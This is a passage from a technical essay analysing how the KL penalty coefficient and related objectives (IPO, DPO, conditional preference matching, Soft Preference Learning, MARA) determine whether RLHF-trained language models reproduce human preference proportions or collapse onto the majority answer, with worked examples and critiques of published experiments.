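IPO doesn't match proportions in general, because it replaces the log-odds of the vote share with a linear function of that share. With an even reference, matching a 70% vote requires τ = 0.2/0.847, or about 0.236. Matching a 90% vote requires τ = 0.4/2.197, or about 0.182, so no single τ matches both. The table gives the majority answer's share under IPO with an even reference.

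| Support for the majority answer | τ = 1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 60% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 73.1% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 55.0% | 69.0% | 88.1% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 59.9% | 83.2% | 98.2% | over 99.99% |
| 100% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

At τ = 0.25, IPO is within about one point of the vote for majorities of up to 70%, because the log-odds of the vote share are nearly linear close to an even split, with a slope of 4, which equals 1/τ. Larger majorities get less than their share, and a unanimous one gets 88.1%. When the minority is large, then, IPO at τ = 0.25 comes close to preference matching without any change to the penalty. This depends on an even reference, and Azar and colleagues weren't aiming for a match.

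IPO also collapses onto the majority answer when τ is small. Near an even split, a given τ in IPO has the same effect as β = 4τ in RLHF, so the two coefficients aren't interchangeable. Chen, He and colleagues showed that with more than two responses, the result also depends on the sampling distribution.

### Published coefficients

Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as typical values of β for both RLHF and DPO, citing Ouyang's team among others. Since then, much reinforcement learning on language models has moved to mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and human preferences aren't used. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied how developers apply the KL penalty in that setting.

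Some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, an open training system from 2025, whose developers argue against any KL penalty because it restricts exploration and uses memory. They also note that Prime-RL, an open training library, seems to have removed its KL term. Training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, kept the penalty but applied it in the loss instead of the reward.

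| Recipe | Method | β | Reward scale | How the penalty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO (2025) | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | none | no effect on a penalty | no penalty |
| Shah and colleagues, number puzzles (2025) | Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.005 | score from a program | token by token, several versions |
| Shah and colleagues, mathematics (2025) | RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt | 0.05 to 1 | 1 if correct, 0 if not | token by token, several versions |
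| Zephyr and Tulu 2 (2023), as Liu and colleagues report | DPO | 0.1 | fixed by the preference loss | whole response |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 0.01 to 0.1, the range that Slocum and colleagues give | shifted but not divided | token by token, in the reward |

You can't rank these recipes by how strongly they favor the majority. In the mathematics runs, someone set the reward for a correct answer to 1, so the reward gap between right and wrong answers doesn't measure how people voted. Ouyang's rewards started as fitted log-odds, but we don't know how much fitting exaggerated them without a comparison against held-out votes.

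DPO fixes the units, but choosing β is still largely trial and error. Zephyr and Tulu 2 both used 0.1, while Liu and colleagues got their best benchmark scores at 0.01 and 0.02 with the same two starting models. Developers choose β for overall response quality, and benchmark scores don't measure whether the model preserves minority preferences.

Whether developers sum or average the token penalties, shown in the last column, can also change the exponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which developers give the reward once, at the end of a response, and spread the penalty over its tokens. If they sum the token penalties, the odds formula applies. If they average the penalties but not the reward, a 100-token response gets only a hundredth of the summed penalty, so a stated β of 0.1 acts like 0.001. The effective coefficient also falls as responses get longer,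 which weakens the penalty on each token.

### Why training can stop short of the optimum

Even if you knew β and the reward's scale, the odds formula would only tell you where training is heading. For the drink example with an even reference, write p for coffee's share and u for the policy's log-odds. The slope of the objective with respect to u is

p(1 − p)(0.847 − βu)

The last factor reaches zero at the optimum, but p(1 − p) also shrinks as the policy increasingly favors coffee, because tea responses become too rare to affect the average. At β = 0.1, where the optimum is 99.98% coffee, a policy that follows this slope at a fixed rate takes about 12 times as long to reach 99% as to reach 90%, and over 200 times as long to reach 99.9%. At β = 1, the policy reaches 69%, one point from its optimum, sooner than it reaches 90% at β = 0.1. Real optimizers adjust their step sizes, so these multiples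 are only a guide, but they suggest that stopping early affects the result most when β is small.

Near-even votes also move the policy slowly. A 51 to 49 vote has a reward gap of 0.04, so at an even starting policy its gradient is about 21 times smaller than for a 70 to 30 vote. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that a language model's gradient nearly vanishes when the reward minus the penalty varies little across the responses that the policy produces. A short training run may therefore leave the policy close to the reference on a near-even preference, even if a small β would eventually sharpen that preference.

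Reinforcement learning can only score responses that the policy samples. Suppose the reference suggests coffee 1% of the time and training samples five responses on each visit to the prompt, as Shah and colleagues did in their mathematics runs. About 95% of visits then produce no coffee response. With the 70 to 30 vote and β = 0.1, the optimal policy suggests coffee 98% of the time, but training may end before the policy has sampled coffee often enough to reach that rate. The policy could still learn about coffee from other prompts, since it uses the same weights for all of them.

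Teams that use the same β also differ in when they stop training. Liu and colleagues report that Zephyr's developers kept the final version of their DPO model even though it had overfitted, because overfitting didn't hurt its performance. Liu and colleagues used the same recipe but chose the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. Both teams used a β of 0.1, but their choices of when to stop can produce different preference proportions.

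### When the code optimizes a different penalty

Developers can't calculate the KL divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues examine two estimators, K1 and K3. Both use ρ, the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. K1 is −ln ρ, the token's share of the log-ratio. K3 is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, which has the same average as K1 but usually varies less from sample to sample.

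Both estimators give the right divergence on average when the samples come from the current policy. But training uses the gradient, which depends on whether the developer puts the estimate in the reward or in the loss. If it is in the reward, training makes responses with a high penalty less likely. If it is in the loss, training differentiates the estimate and ignores how a change in the policy would change the samples.

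Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the stated objective, but putting it in the loss has no effect on average. In the loss, its expected gradient is the average of the gradient of ln π, which is always zero because the probabilities must sum to 1. A developer who sets β = 0.1 this way is therefore training at β = 0 with added noise, and the optimum is to give the highest-reward response every time.

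GRPO's usual choice, K3 in the loss, produces a different penalty. For each token, its gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), with the reference and the policy in reversed order. This forward KL divergence averages over the reference's choices, so it becomes very large if the policy nearly abandons something that the reference often does. For two one-token responses and an even reference, setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives

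reward gap = β × (p − ½)/(p(1 − p))

The next table compares the two penalties for the 70 to 30 vote, with rewards in log-odds and no normalization.

| β | Coffee's share with the stated penalty | Coffee's share with K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 78.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 94.4% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99.4% |

With K3 in the loss, β is no longer an exponent, and tea's share falls roughly in proportion to β when β is small. At β = 0.1, tea still gets 5.6% of the responses, compared with 0.02% under the odds formula. GRPO also divides the reward by its standard deviation, which in a very large group changes coffee's share to ½ + ½/√(1 + β²), or 99.8% at β = 0.1 and 85.4% at β = 1. Both implementation choices are common, and together they give any majority the same share, because the formula doesn't include the vote split.

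Shah and colleagues tested the estimators on two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Several runs with K1 in the loss became unstable. With K3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed completely or partially at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. This was a training failure, not preference collapse. Training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward gave better accuracy on the test problems.

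They also tracked one of the models during training. Its entropy was lower with K1 in the reward, and its forward KL divergence was lower with K3 in the loss. Both results match what the two-drink calculation predicts, although the rewards in these runs came from correct answers, not votes. When samples come from an older version of the policy, as they often do in large training runs, none of the four combinations has the correct gradient for the stated objective.

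## Objectives that weight diversity and the reference separately

As noted earlier, the ordinary KL penalty combines the policy's entropy with the average log-probability of its responses under the reference:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[ln π_ref(y)]

Here H(π) = −E[ln π(y)] is the entropy, which spreads probability. The other average is the negative of the cross-entropy and pulls the policy toward the reference. Nothing forces the two terms to have the same weight. With an entropy weight a and a reference weight b, the objective becomes

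E[r(y)] + a H(π) + b E[ln π_ref(y)]

This is an entropy objective in which the reward is r(y) + b ln π_ref(y), so the rewriting that produced the ordinary optimum works again:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) × e^(r(y)/a)

policy log-odds = (preference log-odds + b × reference log-odds)/a

The reference weight b now determines which response is more likely, and the entropy weight a controls the size of its lead. Suppose the reference model gives coffee a probability of 10% and 70% of people prefer it. Under the ordinary penalty at β = 1, coffee gets 20.6%. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the log-odds are 0.847 − 0.220 ≈ 0.628, so coffee gets 65.2%. Lowering a to 0.5 raises that to 77.8%. Coffee leads whenever b is below about 0.39, whatever the value of a.

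The change is larger for long texts. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer a response whose twenty extra tokens made it a million times less probable than its rival. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, that response gets 36.8% of the pair's probability, compared with almost none under the ordinary penalty at β = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 gives it exactly 70% for every reference.

### Why matching requires the entropy term

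Xiao and colleagues prove that there is essentially no other way to get a match. They add a function R of each response's probability to its reward, and ask which R makes the optimal policy match the reward model for every reward function. They require every reward function because a wrong penalty can match a particular one by accident. For example, if the reference model suggests coffee 30% of the time, a KL penalty with β = 0.5 happens to reproduce a 70% vote for coffee.

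With k possible responses, the objective is the sum of π_i × (r_i + R(π_i)). The probabilities must add up to 1, so the proof introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0

If the policy matches, each π_i is e^(r_i) divided by a total that is the same for all responses. Each reward therefore equals ln π_i plus a constant, and substituting this gives

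R(π) + π R′(π) = −ln π + c

Different rewards produce different probabilities, so a match for every reward function means that the equation must hold for every π between 0 and 1. (With three or more responses, c must also be the same number throughout, because any two probabilities can each occur alongside the same small third one.) Differentiating both sides gives

π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are the second derivative of π R(π). That second derivative is therefore −1/π, and integrating twice and dividing by π gives

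R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount to every response. In the average over the policy, each response contributes π × C₂/π = C₂, so the last term always totals k × C₂. The remaining term, −ln π, averages to the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. This is their Theorem 1.

Theorem 2 lets R differ between responses, so it covers the KL penalty, R = −β ln π + β ln π_ref(y). The solution is the same as before, except that C₂ may now vary with the response. C₁ must still be constant, and the term in its place, β ln π_ref(y), is constant only if the reference is uniform. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF does not match preferences, although they also discuss an exception, a uniform reference with β = 1.

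The proof relies on the exponential in the Bradley–Terry model. Taking a logarithm turns the softmax's denominator into an additive constant, which drops out. Another theorem in the paper covers models that replace the exponential with a different increasing function, but its proof also treats the denominator as an additive constant, which it generally isn't in those models. Suppose a response's strength equals its reward, with 7 for coffee and 3 for tea. The theorem's formula gives R = −π/2, and the policy that maximizes the resulting objective always suggests coffee instead of suggesting it 70% of the time.

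### Why other divergences don't match

An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference's responses. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives

f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the KL divergence, f(u) is u ln u and its derivative is ln u + 1, so solving for the ratio gives an exponential of the reward, as a match requires. With any other f-divergence, the ratio is some other function of the reward, and no choice of β gives a match for every vote.

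Under the chi-squared divergence, where f(u) = (u − 1)², with two drinks and an even reference, coffee's share is ½ + (reward difference)/(8β), capped at 100%. At β = 1, a 70% vote gives coffee 60.6%. Lowering β to about 0.53 brings coffee's share up to 70%, but a 90% vote then gives coffee every response. The forward KL divergence from the previous section, also an f-divergence, gave coffee 68.3% at β = 1 for the same 70% vote.

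The formula Xiao and colleagues print for this case leaves out λ. It gives 58.7% for the first chi-squared example if tea's reward is zero. Its answer also changes if you add a constant to both rewards, even though doing so can't affect the true optimum. Their conclusion still holds when λ is included.

### What happens without the reference

Preference matching RLHF sets a = 1 and b = 0, so its objective is the average reward plus the entropy. Xiao and colleagues point out that it has no coefficient to tune, unlike maximum entropy reinforcement learning, an older method that adds entropy with an adjustable weight. The coefficient is unnecessary only if the rewards are already log-odds. In their own experiments, they divide the reward by β and try several values of β.

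In practice the objective failed to produce readable text. The OPT-1.3B model that Xiao and colleagues trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,344, roughly equivalent to choosing each token evenly from 2,344 candidates, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48. The paper's examples of unnatural text come from the Llama model, despite this smaller gap. Perplexity can miss such text because the team computed it on each model's own responses, and a model that keeps repeating one phrase with high probability gets a low perplexity.

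Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the number of possible responses. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^L strings of L tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. The reward model was trained on comparisons between fluent answers, so it may score gibberish almost arbitrarily. If it scores gibberish about as highly as fluent text, an entropy term with no reference spreads the policy evenly over all the strings.

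A simplified language shows how much the reference contributes to fluency. Suppose that at each position the reference splits 99% of its probability equally among ten sensible tokens and divides the other 1% among the remaining 31,990. The table sets a = 1 and compares the effect of b on the drink example with its effect on fluency. The third column assumes that all texts have the same reward. The last column gives the extra reward that texts made only of sensible tokens would need to make up half of all 20-token responses.

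| Reference weight b | Coffee's share (10% reference, 70% vote) | Senseless tokens at each position | Extra reward that fluent texts need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 1% | none |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 85% | 38 |
| 0.1 | 65.2% | 99.9% | 136 |
| 0 | 70% | 99.97% | 161 |

Real models have less evenly spread tails than this, so the exact figures mean little. But a small reference weight seems to bring two fluent texts close to the right proportions relative to each other while leaving both with a negligible share of the total probability. A reward difference of 38 means odds of about 3 × 10^16 to 1, which no ordinary reward model would learn from comparisons between fluent answers.

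Xiao and colleagues also show that adding entropy is equivalent to maximizing the reward under a worst-case distortion of limited size. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found little sign that this equivalence protects the policy from errors in the reward model. The entropy term did not explain why some runs stayed stable, and runs with an entropy term and no KL penalty often over-optimized the reward, in some configurations even at low learning rates.

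SimPO, by contrast, trains on a fixed set of comparisons and performs well without a reference model, even though it can be derived from the same maximum entropy objective. A plausible explanation is that SimPO scores only texts from its dataset, so it never rewards the model for gibberish the model generates itself.

### Dropping the reference only for likely text

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, conditional preference matching, removes the reference's influence only among responses the reference is reasonably likely to produce. Responses whose reference probability is at or above a threshold get only the entropy term, and those below it get the ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to e^r(y) above the threshold and to π_ref(y) e^r(y) below it.

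Their Theorem 4 guarantees that responses above the threshold appear in the right proportions relative to one another. It holds for any set of responses, sensible or not, so it doesn't show that the threshold picks out meaningful text. It also doesn't establish how much of the policy's total probability goes to the set, or what happens to a pair of responses on opposite sides of the threshold.

With a threshold of 10% and a 70 to 30 vote for coffee, a two-point change in the reference can change coffee's share by more than fifty points. If the reference suggests coffee 11% of the time, both drinks are above the threshold and coffee gets 70%. If the reference suggests it 9% of the time, coffee gets 17.4%, slightly less than the 18.8% it would get under the ordinary penalty at β = 1.

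An earlier form of the objective multiplies each response below the threshold by a small constant instead of its reference probability. As that constant approaches zero, the policy's probability of producing those responses falls to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced the constant because very small values made training harder, so this stronger guarantee doesn't apply to the version they used.

The published definition compares the threshold with the probability of a whole response, but in the experiments the team probably compared it with the probability of each token. They used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and at most ten responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.1 or more. The responses averaged over 200 tokens, and at a typical token probability of 0.2, a text of that length has a probability of about 10^−140. Under the published definition, practically every response would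 fall below the threshold and the method would reduce to the ordinary penalty, yet the trained models behaved differently from models trained with that penalty.

If so, the optimal policy multiplies e^r(y) by the reference probabilities of the rare tokens only. The probabilities of two texts without rare tokens still match the vote. But if the coffee text contains one token with a reference probability of 0.05 and the tea text has no token below the threshold, coffee gets 10.4% of the pair's probability even though 70% of people prefer it.

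A threshold on tokens deals with gibberish. In the simplified language above, a threshold of 0.05 leaves senseless tokens with about 0.1% of the probability at each position and lets texts made of sensible tokens match their rewards. But the result depends on where the threshold is set, and Xiao and colleagues concede that their way of judging whether text is natural is "somewhat arbitrary".

### Soft Preference Learning

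Slocum and colleagues keep the reference for every response but give it less weight than the entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses the objective from the start of this section, with α for a and β for b. They say that a = 1 recovers proportional representation, but they add in their formal statement that the reference still acts as a prior. With the 10% reference, a = 1 and b = 0.1, coffee gets the 65.2% calculated earlier, not 70%.

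They also derive a version that needs no reward model, by the same steps that lead to DPO. For each pair in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−ln σ(a ln(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − b ln(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)))

When a = b, this is the DPO loss, so a developer starting from DPO only has to change the coefficient on the policy's term. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same split for the opposite purpose, setting a below b to make the policy less varied. For a 70 to 30 vote, the loss is lowest when a times the policy's log-odds minus b times the reference's log-odds equals 0.847.

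The loss also has DPO's problem with unanimous labels, because infinite log-odds stay infinite when divided by a larger a. Separate weights can correct the exponent on a vote, but they can't recover a 30% minority that is missing from the labels.

### Temperature on whole texts and on single tokens

The optimum with separate weights is the ordinary optimum at β = b with every response's probability raised to the power b/a and then rescaled to add up to 1. In the 10% example, the ordinary optimum at β = 0.1 has odds of about 532 to 1 for coffee. With a = 1 the power is 0.1, so the odds fall to the tenth root of 532, or about 1.87 to 1, which gives coffee a probability of 65.2%.

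Increasing a model's sampling temperature also raises probabilities to a power below 1, so Slocum and colleagues call a/b a global temperature. Ordinary sampling at temperature T works on one token at a time. It raises the probabilities of the possible next tokens to the power 1/T, rescales them, draws a token, and repeats.

Suppose a policy writes two-token answers. The first token is "coffee" 70% of the time and "tea" 30%. The second token is "hot" or "iced" with equal probability after "coffee", and always "hot" after "tea". The table shows what a temperature of 2 does in each case.

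| Answer | Original policy | Temperature on the whole text | Temperature on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, hot | 35% | 34.2% | 30.2% |
| coffee, iced | 35% | 34.2% | 30.2% |
| tea, hot | 30% | 31.6% | 39.6% |

The whole-text temperature takes the square roots of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 and rescales them. The token temperature takes the square roots of 0.7 and 0.3 for the first token and rescales them to 60.4% and 39.6%. Coffee's share then divides equally between its two endings, giving each 30.2%. The least likely answer, originally at 30%, becomes the most likely at 39.6%, because the token temperature flattens the first-token probabilities regardless of how many endings follow each token.

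A global temperature never changes the ranking of whole texts by probability, which Slocum and colleagues count as an advantage, but it can change the ranking of opinions. Suppose one coffee text has 60% of the probability and ten tea texts have 4% each. A global temperature of 2 reduces coffee to 27.9% because each of the ten tea texts gains probability. If the first token names the drink, a token temperature of 2 leaves coffee ahead with 55.1%.

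Preserving the order of texts doesn't prevent gibberish either. In the simplified language, token probabilities are the same at every position regardless of the preceding text, so global and token temperature give identical results. Either one raises the share of senseless tokens from 1% to 27% at a temperature of 1.4 and to 85% at 2. Yet the models that Slocum and colleagues trained stayed largely coherent at a global temperature of 2, while token temperatures above 1 quickly damaged the text.

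The formula for the optimum doesn't explain that difference. A more likely reason is that their loss compares only responses from the dataset, so it doesn't reward moving probability onto meaningless strings, and training ends well before the optimum. A reinforcement-learning version with the same weights would lack that protection, because it samples its own responses and its reward includes a bonus for variety.

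## What experiments on trained models show

The odds formula predicts that dividing β by ten will multiply the effect of a reward difference on the policy's log-odds by ten, and that two responses with equal rewards will keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. Both predictions hold in simulations small enough for training to reach the optimum. Experiments on language models give mixed results.

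### Simulations that can reach the optimum

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trained simulated policies that choose among a fixed set of tokens. In one simulation, two regions of the token set earned high rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The reference policy gave these regions log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, respectively, making the lower-reward region 6.7 times as likely as the other.

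The formula predicts that the two options become equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, where the reference's contribution of −1.9 to the log-odds of the higher-reward option cancels the reward difference's contribution of 0.25/β. GX-Chen and colleagues trained policies at a range of coefficients, and the policy's preference switched from the lower-reward option to the higher-reward one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The formula gives odds of 0.79 and 1.82 for the higher-reward option at those values. Since the crossover depends on both the reward term and the reference term, the simulation tests the two together.

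Two other simulations varied the rewards and the reference probabilities separately. When the high-reward options had different rewards but the same reference probability, a small β put nearly all the probability on the best one. A large β spread it over more of the good options but also left more on the bad ones. When the rewards were equal and the reference probabilities differed, no value of β made the option with the lower reference probability the more likely one. Nicolicioiu and colleagues got the same result for tied rewards in their toy problem.

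These simulations used rewards that the researchers chose, not votes. They confirm the step from rewards to policy, but they don't test whether a reward model's scores have the right scale.

### A tie that training did not preserve

GX-Chen and colleagues then tested equal rewards on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Because the two answers have equal rewards, at the optimum the model should give them in the same ratio as before training.

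With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of coefficients and random seeds ended up producing a single answer. In most of these runs the answer was 1, which the untrained model already produced most often.

GX-Chen and colleagues present this collapse as a consequence of the objective, which does nothing to help the less likely answer. That explains why the model didn't move toward an even split, but not why the second answer disappeared, unless the untrained model almost never gave it. It also doesn't explain why any runs settled on 2, as some must have if most, but not all, of the collapsed runs settled on 1. At the optimum, 2 can't be more likely than 1, because both have the same reward and 1 has a higher reference probability.

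The likely cause is the path that training takes. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score per answer, the gradient of the average reward raises each correct answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability. Suppose the model starts by giving a correctly formatted 1 in 30% of its responses, a correctly formatted 2 in 10%, and something wrong in the other 60%. The score for 1 then rises three times as fast as the score for 2, so 1 extends its lead while the model is still learning the format. The KL penalty should later reverse this, but the correction is weak when β is small and slow once the model has nearly stopped producing 2. If an early batch happens to contain more correct 2s, the same process can favor 2 instead.

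So a model can stop giving one of two equally good answers even though the optimal policy gives both. If this also happens with human preferences, a policy that always gives the majority's answer doesn't prove that β was too small.

The team's remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards instead of the penalty. It picks the most likely response above a quality threshold as an anchor. Every other response above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of how many times less likely it is than the anchor under the reference model. This cancels the reference term exactly, so all responses above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum. In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format.

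An even split is the right target for that task, but it isn't preference matching. If coffee and tea both pass the threshold, a model at MARA's optimum suggests each half the time, whether people voted 51 to 49 or 90 to 10.

### The preference matching divergence

Xiao and colleagues used a metric closer to preference proportions, called preference matching divergence. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and computed the share of the pair's combined probability that the policy gives to each. They also computed the shares that the reward model implies for the same pair. The metric is the KL divergence of the policy's shares from the reward model's, averaged over the test prompts, so a perfect match gives zero.

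For example, if the policy suggests coffee 20.6% of the time and the reward model implies 70%, the divergence for that pair is 0.52. If the policy always suggests coffee, the divergence is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and if the policy always suggests tea, the divergence is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20.

The team trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on full-hh-rlhf, a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with 112,000 training examples. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm Ouyang's team used. The table compares the ordinary KL penalty with conditional preference matching, which drops the reference model's influence above a probability threshold. For conditional preference matching, the table shows only the best of the three thresholds they tried, but all three beat the ordinary penalty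 in every row.

| Model | β | Ordinary penalty | Best conditional variant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

Xiao and colleagues summarize the improvement as 29% to 41%. The 41% comes from OPT at β = 0.1, but their theory calls for β = 1, where OPT improves by 24%.

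The average divergences under the ordinary penalty are too large to come only from the policy exaggerating the reward model's preferences. A policy that only exaggerates always gives the higher-scoring response at least the share the reward model implies. That share is at least 50%, so the divergence can't exceed −ln 0.5, or 0.693, on any pair. Every average is well above that, so much of the divergence must come from pairs in which the policy gives the lower-scoring response far more than the reward model implies. The lopsided reference policies described earlier have this effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the reference policy's influence than of collapse onto the majority answer.

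Comparing the table's rows doesn't isolate the effect of β, because the team's target uses the reward divided by β and so changes with each row. At β = 0.1 the target is extremely lopsided. The next table shows how this affects the drink example, with a 70 to 30 vote and a reference model that suggests coffee 10% of the time.

| Policy | Divergence at β = 1 | Divergence at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
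| Unchanged from the reference (10% coffee) | 0.79 | 7.30 |
| Optimal under the ordinary penalty | 0.52 | 0.002 |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gets an almost perfect score even though it suggests tea, which 30% of people prefer, in only 0.2% of its responses. Llama's lower divergence at β = 0.1 is therefore not evidence that the minority preference was better represented at that setting.

### How far the policies moved

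The ordinary policies stayed close to the reference. Xiao and colleagues report KL divergences of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01 for Llama at the three coefficients, and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00 for OPT. They define KL divergence over whole responses, but these figures must be averages per token. They report an entropy of 0.92 for Llama at β = 0.1, and if that covered a whole response of 131 tokens, the perplexity would be close to 1 instead of the reported 5.48.

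Multiplying the per-token divergence from the reference by the average length gives 1 to 7 for a Llama response and less than 0.5 for an OPT response at β = 1. These shifts are modest compared with the gap in log-probability between two long texts, which was around 14 in the rough calculation for 100-token responses. At β = 1, the results mostly reflect the reference policy, so they can't show where longer training would have led.

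Response length also complicates the comparison between methods. Responses averaged 89 to 131 tokens under the ordinary penalty and 207 to 257 under the conditional variants. At the lowest threshold the average was 256 or 257 in all six settings, which suggests that nearly every response reached a length limit. Responses that stop at the same limit have the same length, so length no longer makes one vastly less probable than another. This alone could account for some of the improvement in the divergence.

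Entropy was lower under conditional preference matching than under the ordinary penalty in all 18 settings, even though the method adds an entropy term that should spread the policy's probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the method concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold.

If the figures are per token, response length is another possible explanation, because the objective rewards the entropy of the whole response. A policy can raise that total by writing longer answers, without recommending a wider range of things. For Llama at β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, entropy of 0.79 per token over 254 tokens gives a total of about 200, compared with about 113 for the ordinary penalty (1.05 per token over 108 tokens). By this rough calculation, total entropy rose in 17 of the 18 settings.

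### Whether a larger penalty brings back variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that raising β reduced variety, although raising it should help if a small β causes the loss of variety.

Researchers trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 for the main experiments. To measure variety, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, then counted distinct word sequences, measured the distance between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and checked how often a classifier judged that two summaries contradicted each other. By the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than those of the supervised model it started from. The third measure showed no meaningful difference.

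They then varied the KL coefficient. A larger one made the summaries worse, as they expected, but it also made them less varied.

This pattern can't hold at the optimum over the whole range of β. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the supervised model, which Kirk and colleagues had found to be more varied, so a large enough penalty would restore that variety if training reached the optimum. The runs with larger penalties probably didn't reach it. The team kept most training settings the same for all runs and updated only the last 20% of the network's layers, so a setting that worked at β = 0.05 may have worked badly at other values. They don't give a cause.

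The 2023 sweep covers one task and one model, and it measures variety among summaries, which is different from the proportions of opinions. Still, it directly tested the practical advice to raise β and found that it didn't work.

Reinforcement learning also may not reduce variety much on every kind of prompt. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in early tests on instruction following, although they suspect that their measures work poorly on long responses. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a learned reward model and tested it on creative questions. By one measure, the untrained model gave an average of 4.01 meaningfully different answers. After training with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, the averages were 3.96 and 3.88, and both changes were well within the standard error of about 0.25. Variety in wording went up, while variety in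 meaning went down slightly. MARA reached 4.14 with the ordinary penalty and 4.62 with the forward KL penalty, and only the second is clearly above the untrained model.

### Raising only the entropy weight

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives the entropy term and the reference term separate weights, a and b. They kept b at 0.1 and raised a. At a = 0.1 the method is ordinary DPO. Raising a lowers both exponents in the optimal policy, 1/a on the preference odds and b/a on the reference odds, whereas changing β in the ordinary penalty alters only the exponent on the preference odds. These experiments therefore don't isolate the influence of the preferences from that of the reference policy.

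The first experiment fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's comparisons for 5,000 steps of eight examples each, using eight ratios of a to b from 1 to 11. For four of these ratios, the table gives the share the formula predicts for a 70% majority with an even reference.

| Ratio a/b | Entropy weight a | Predicted share for a 70% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 98.6% |
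| 4 | 0.4 | 89.3% |
| 11 | 1.1 | 68.4% |

The team didn't measure shares like these. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored their variety with embeddings and with GPT-4o mini as a judge. They measured quality with a chat benchmark, a separate reward model and the responses' probability under the reference model.

As the entropy weight increased, variety generally rose and quality eventually fell. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO at higher token temperatures in all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. When sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens were added, it still beat every alternative in six of the nine. The judge's rating of variety in content fell at the highest settings, apparently because the judge rated poor responses as less diverse.

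Slocum and colleagues conclude that the method works best somewhere between DPO and a = 1, the setting they associate with full proportionality. But they tested no values between a = 0.4 and a = 1.1 in this experiment, so the best setting could lie anywhere in a wide range. Their finding is also about overall quality, and a policy that represents a 30% minority fairly could still score worse on a benchmark made up mostly of programming and business questions.

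### Variety in mathematics

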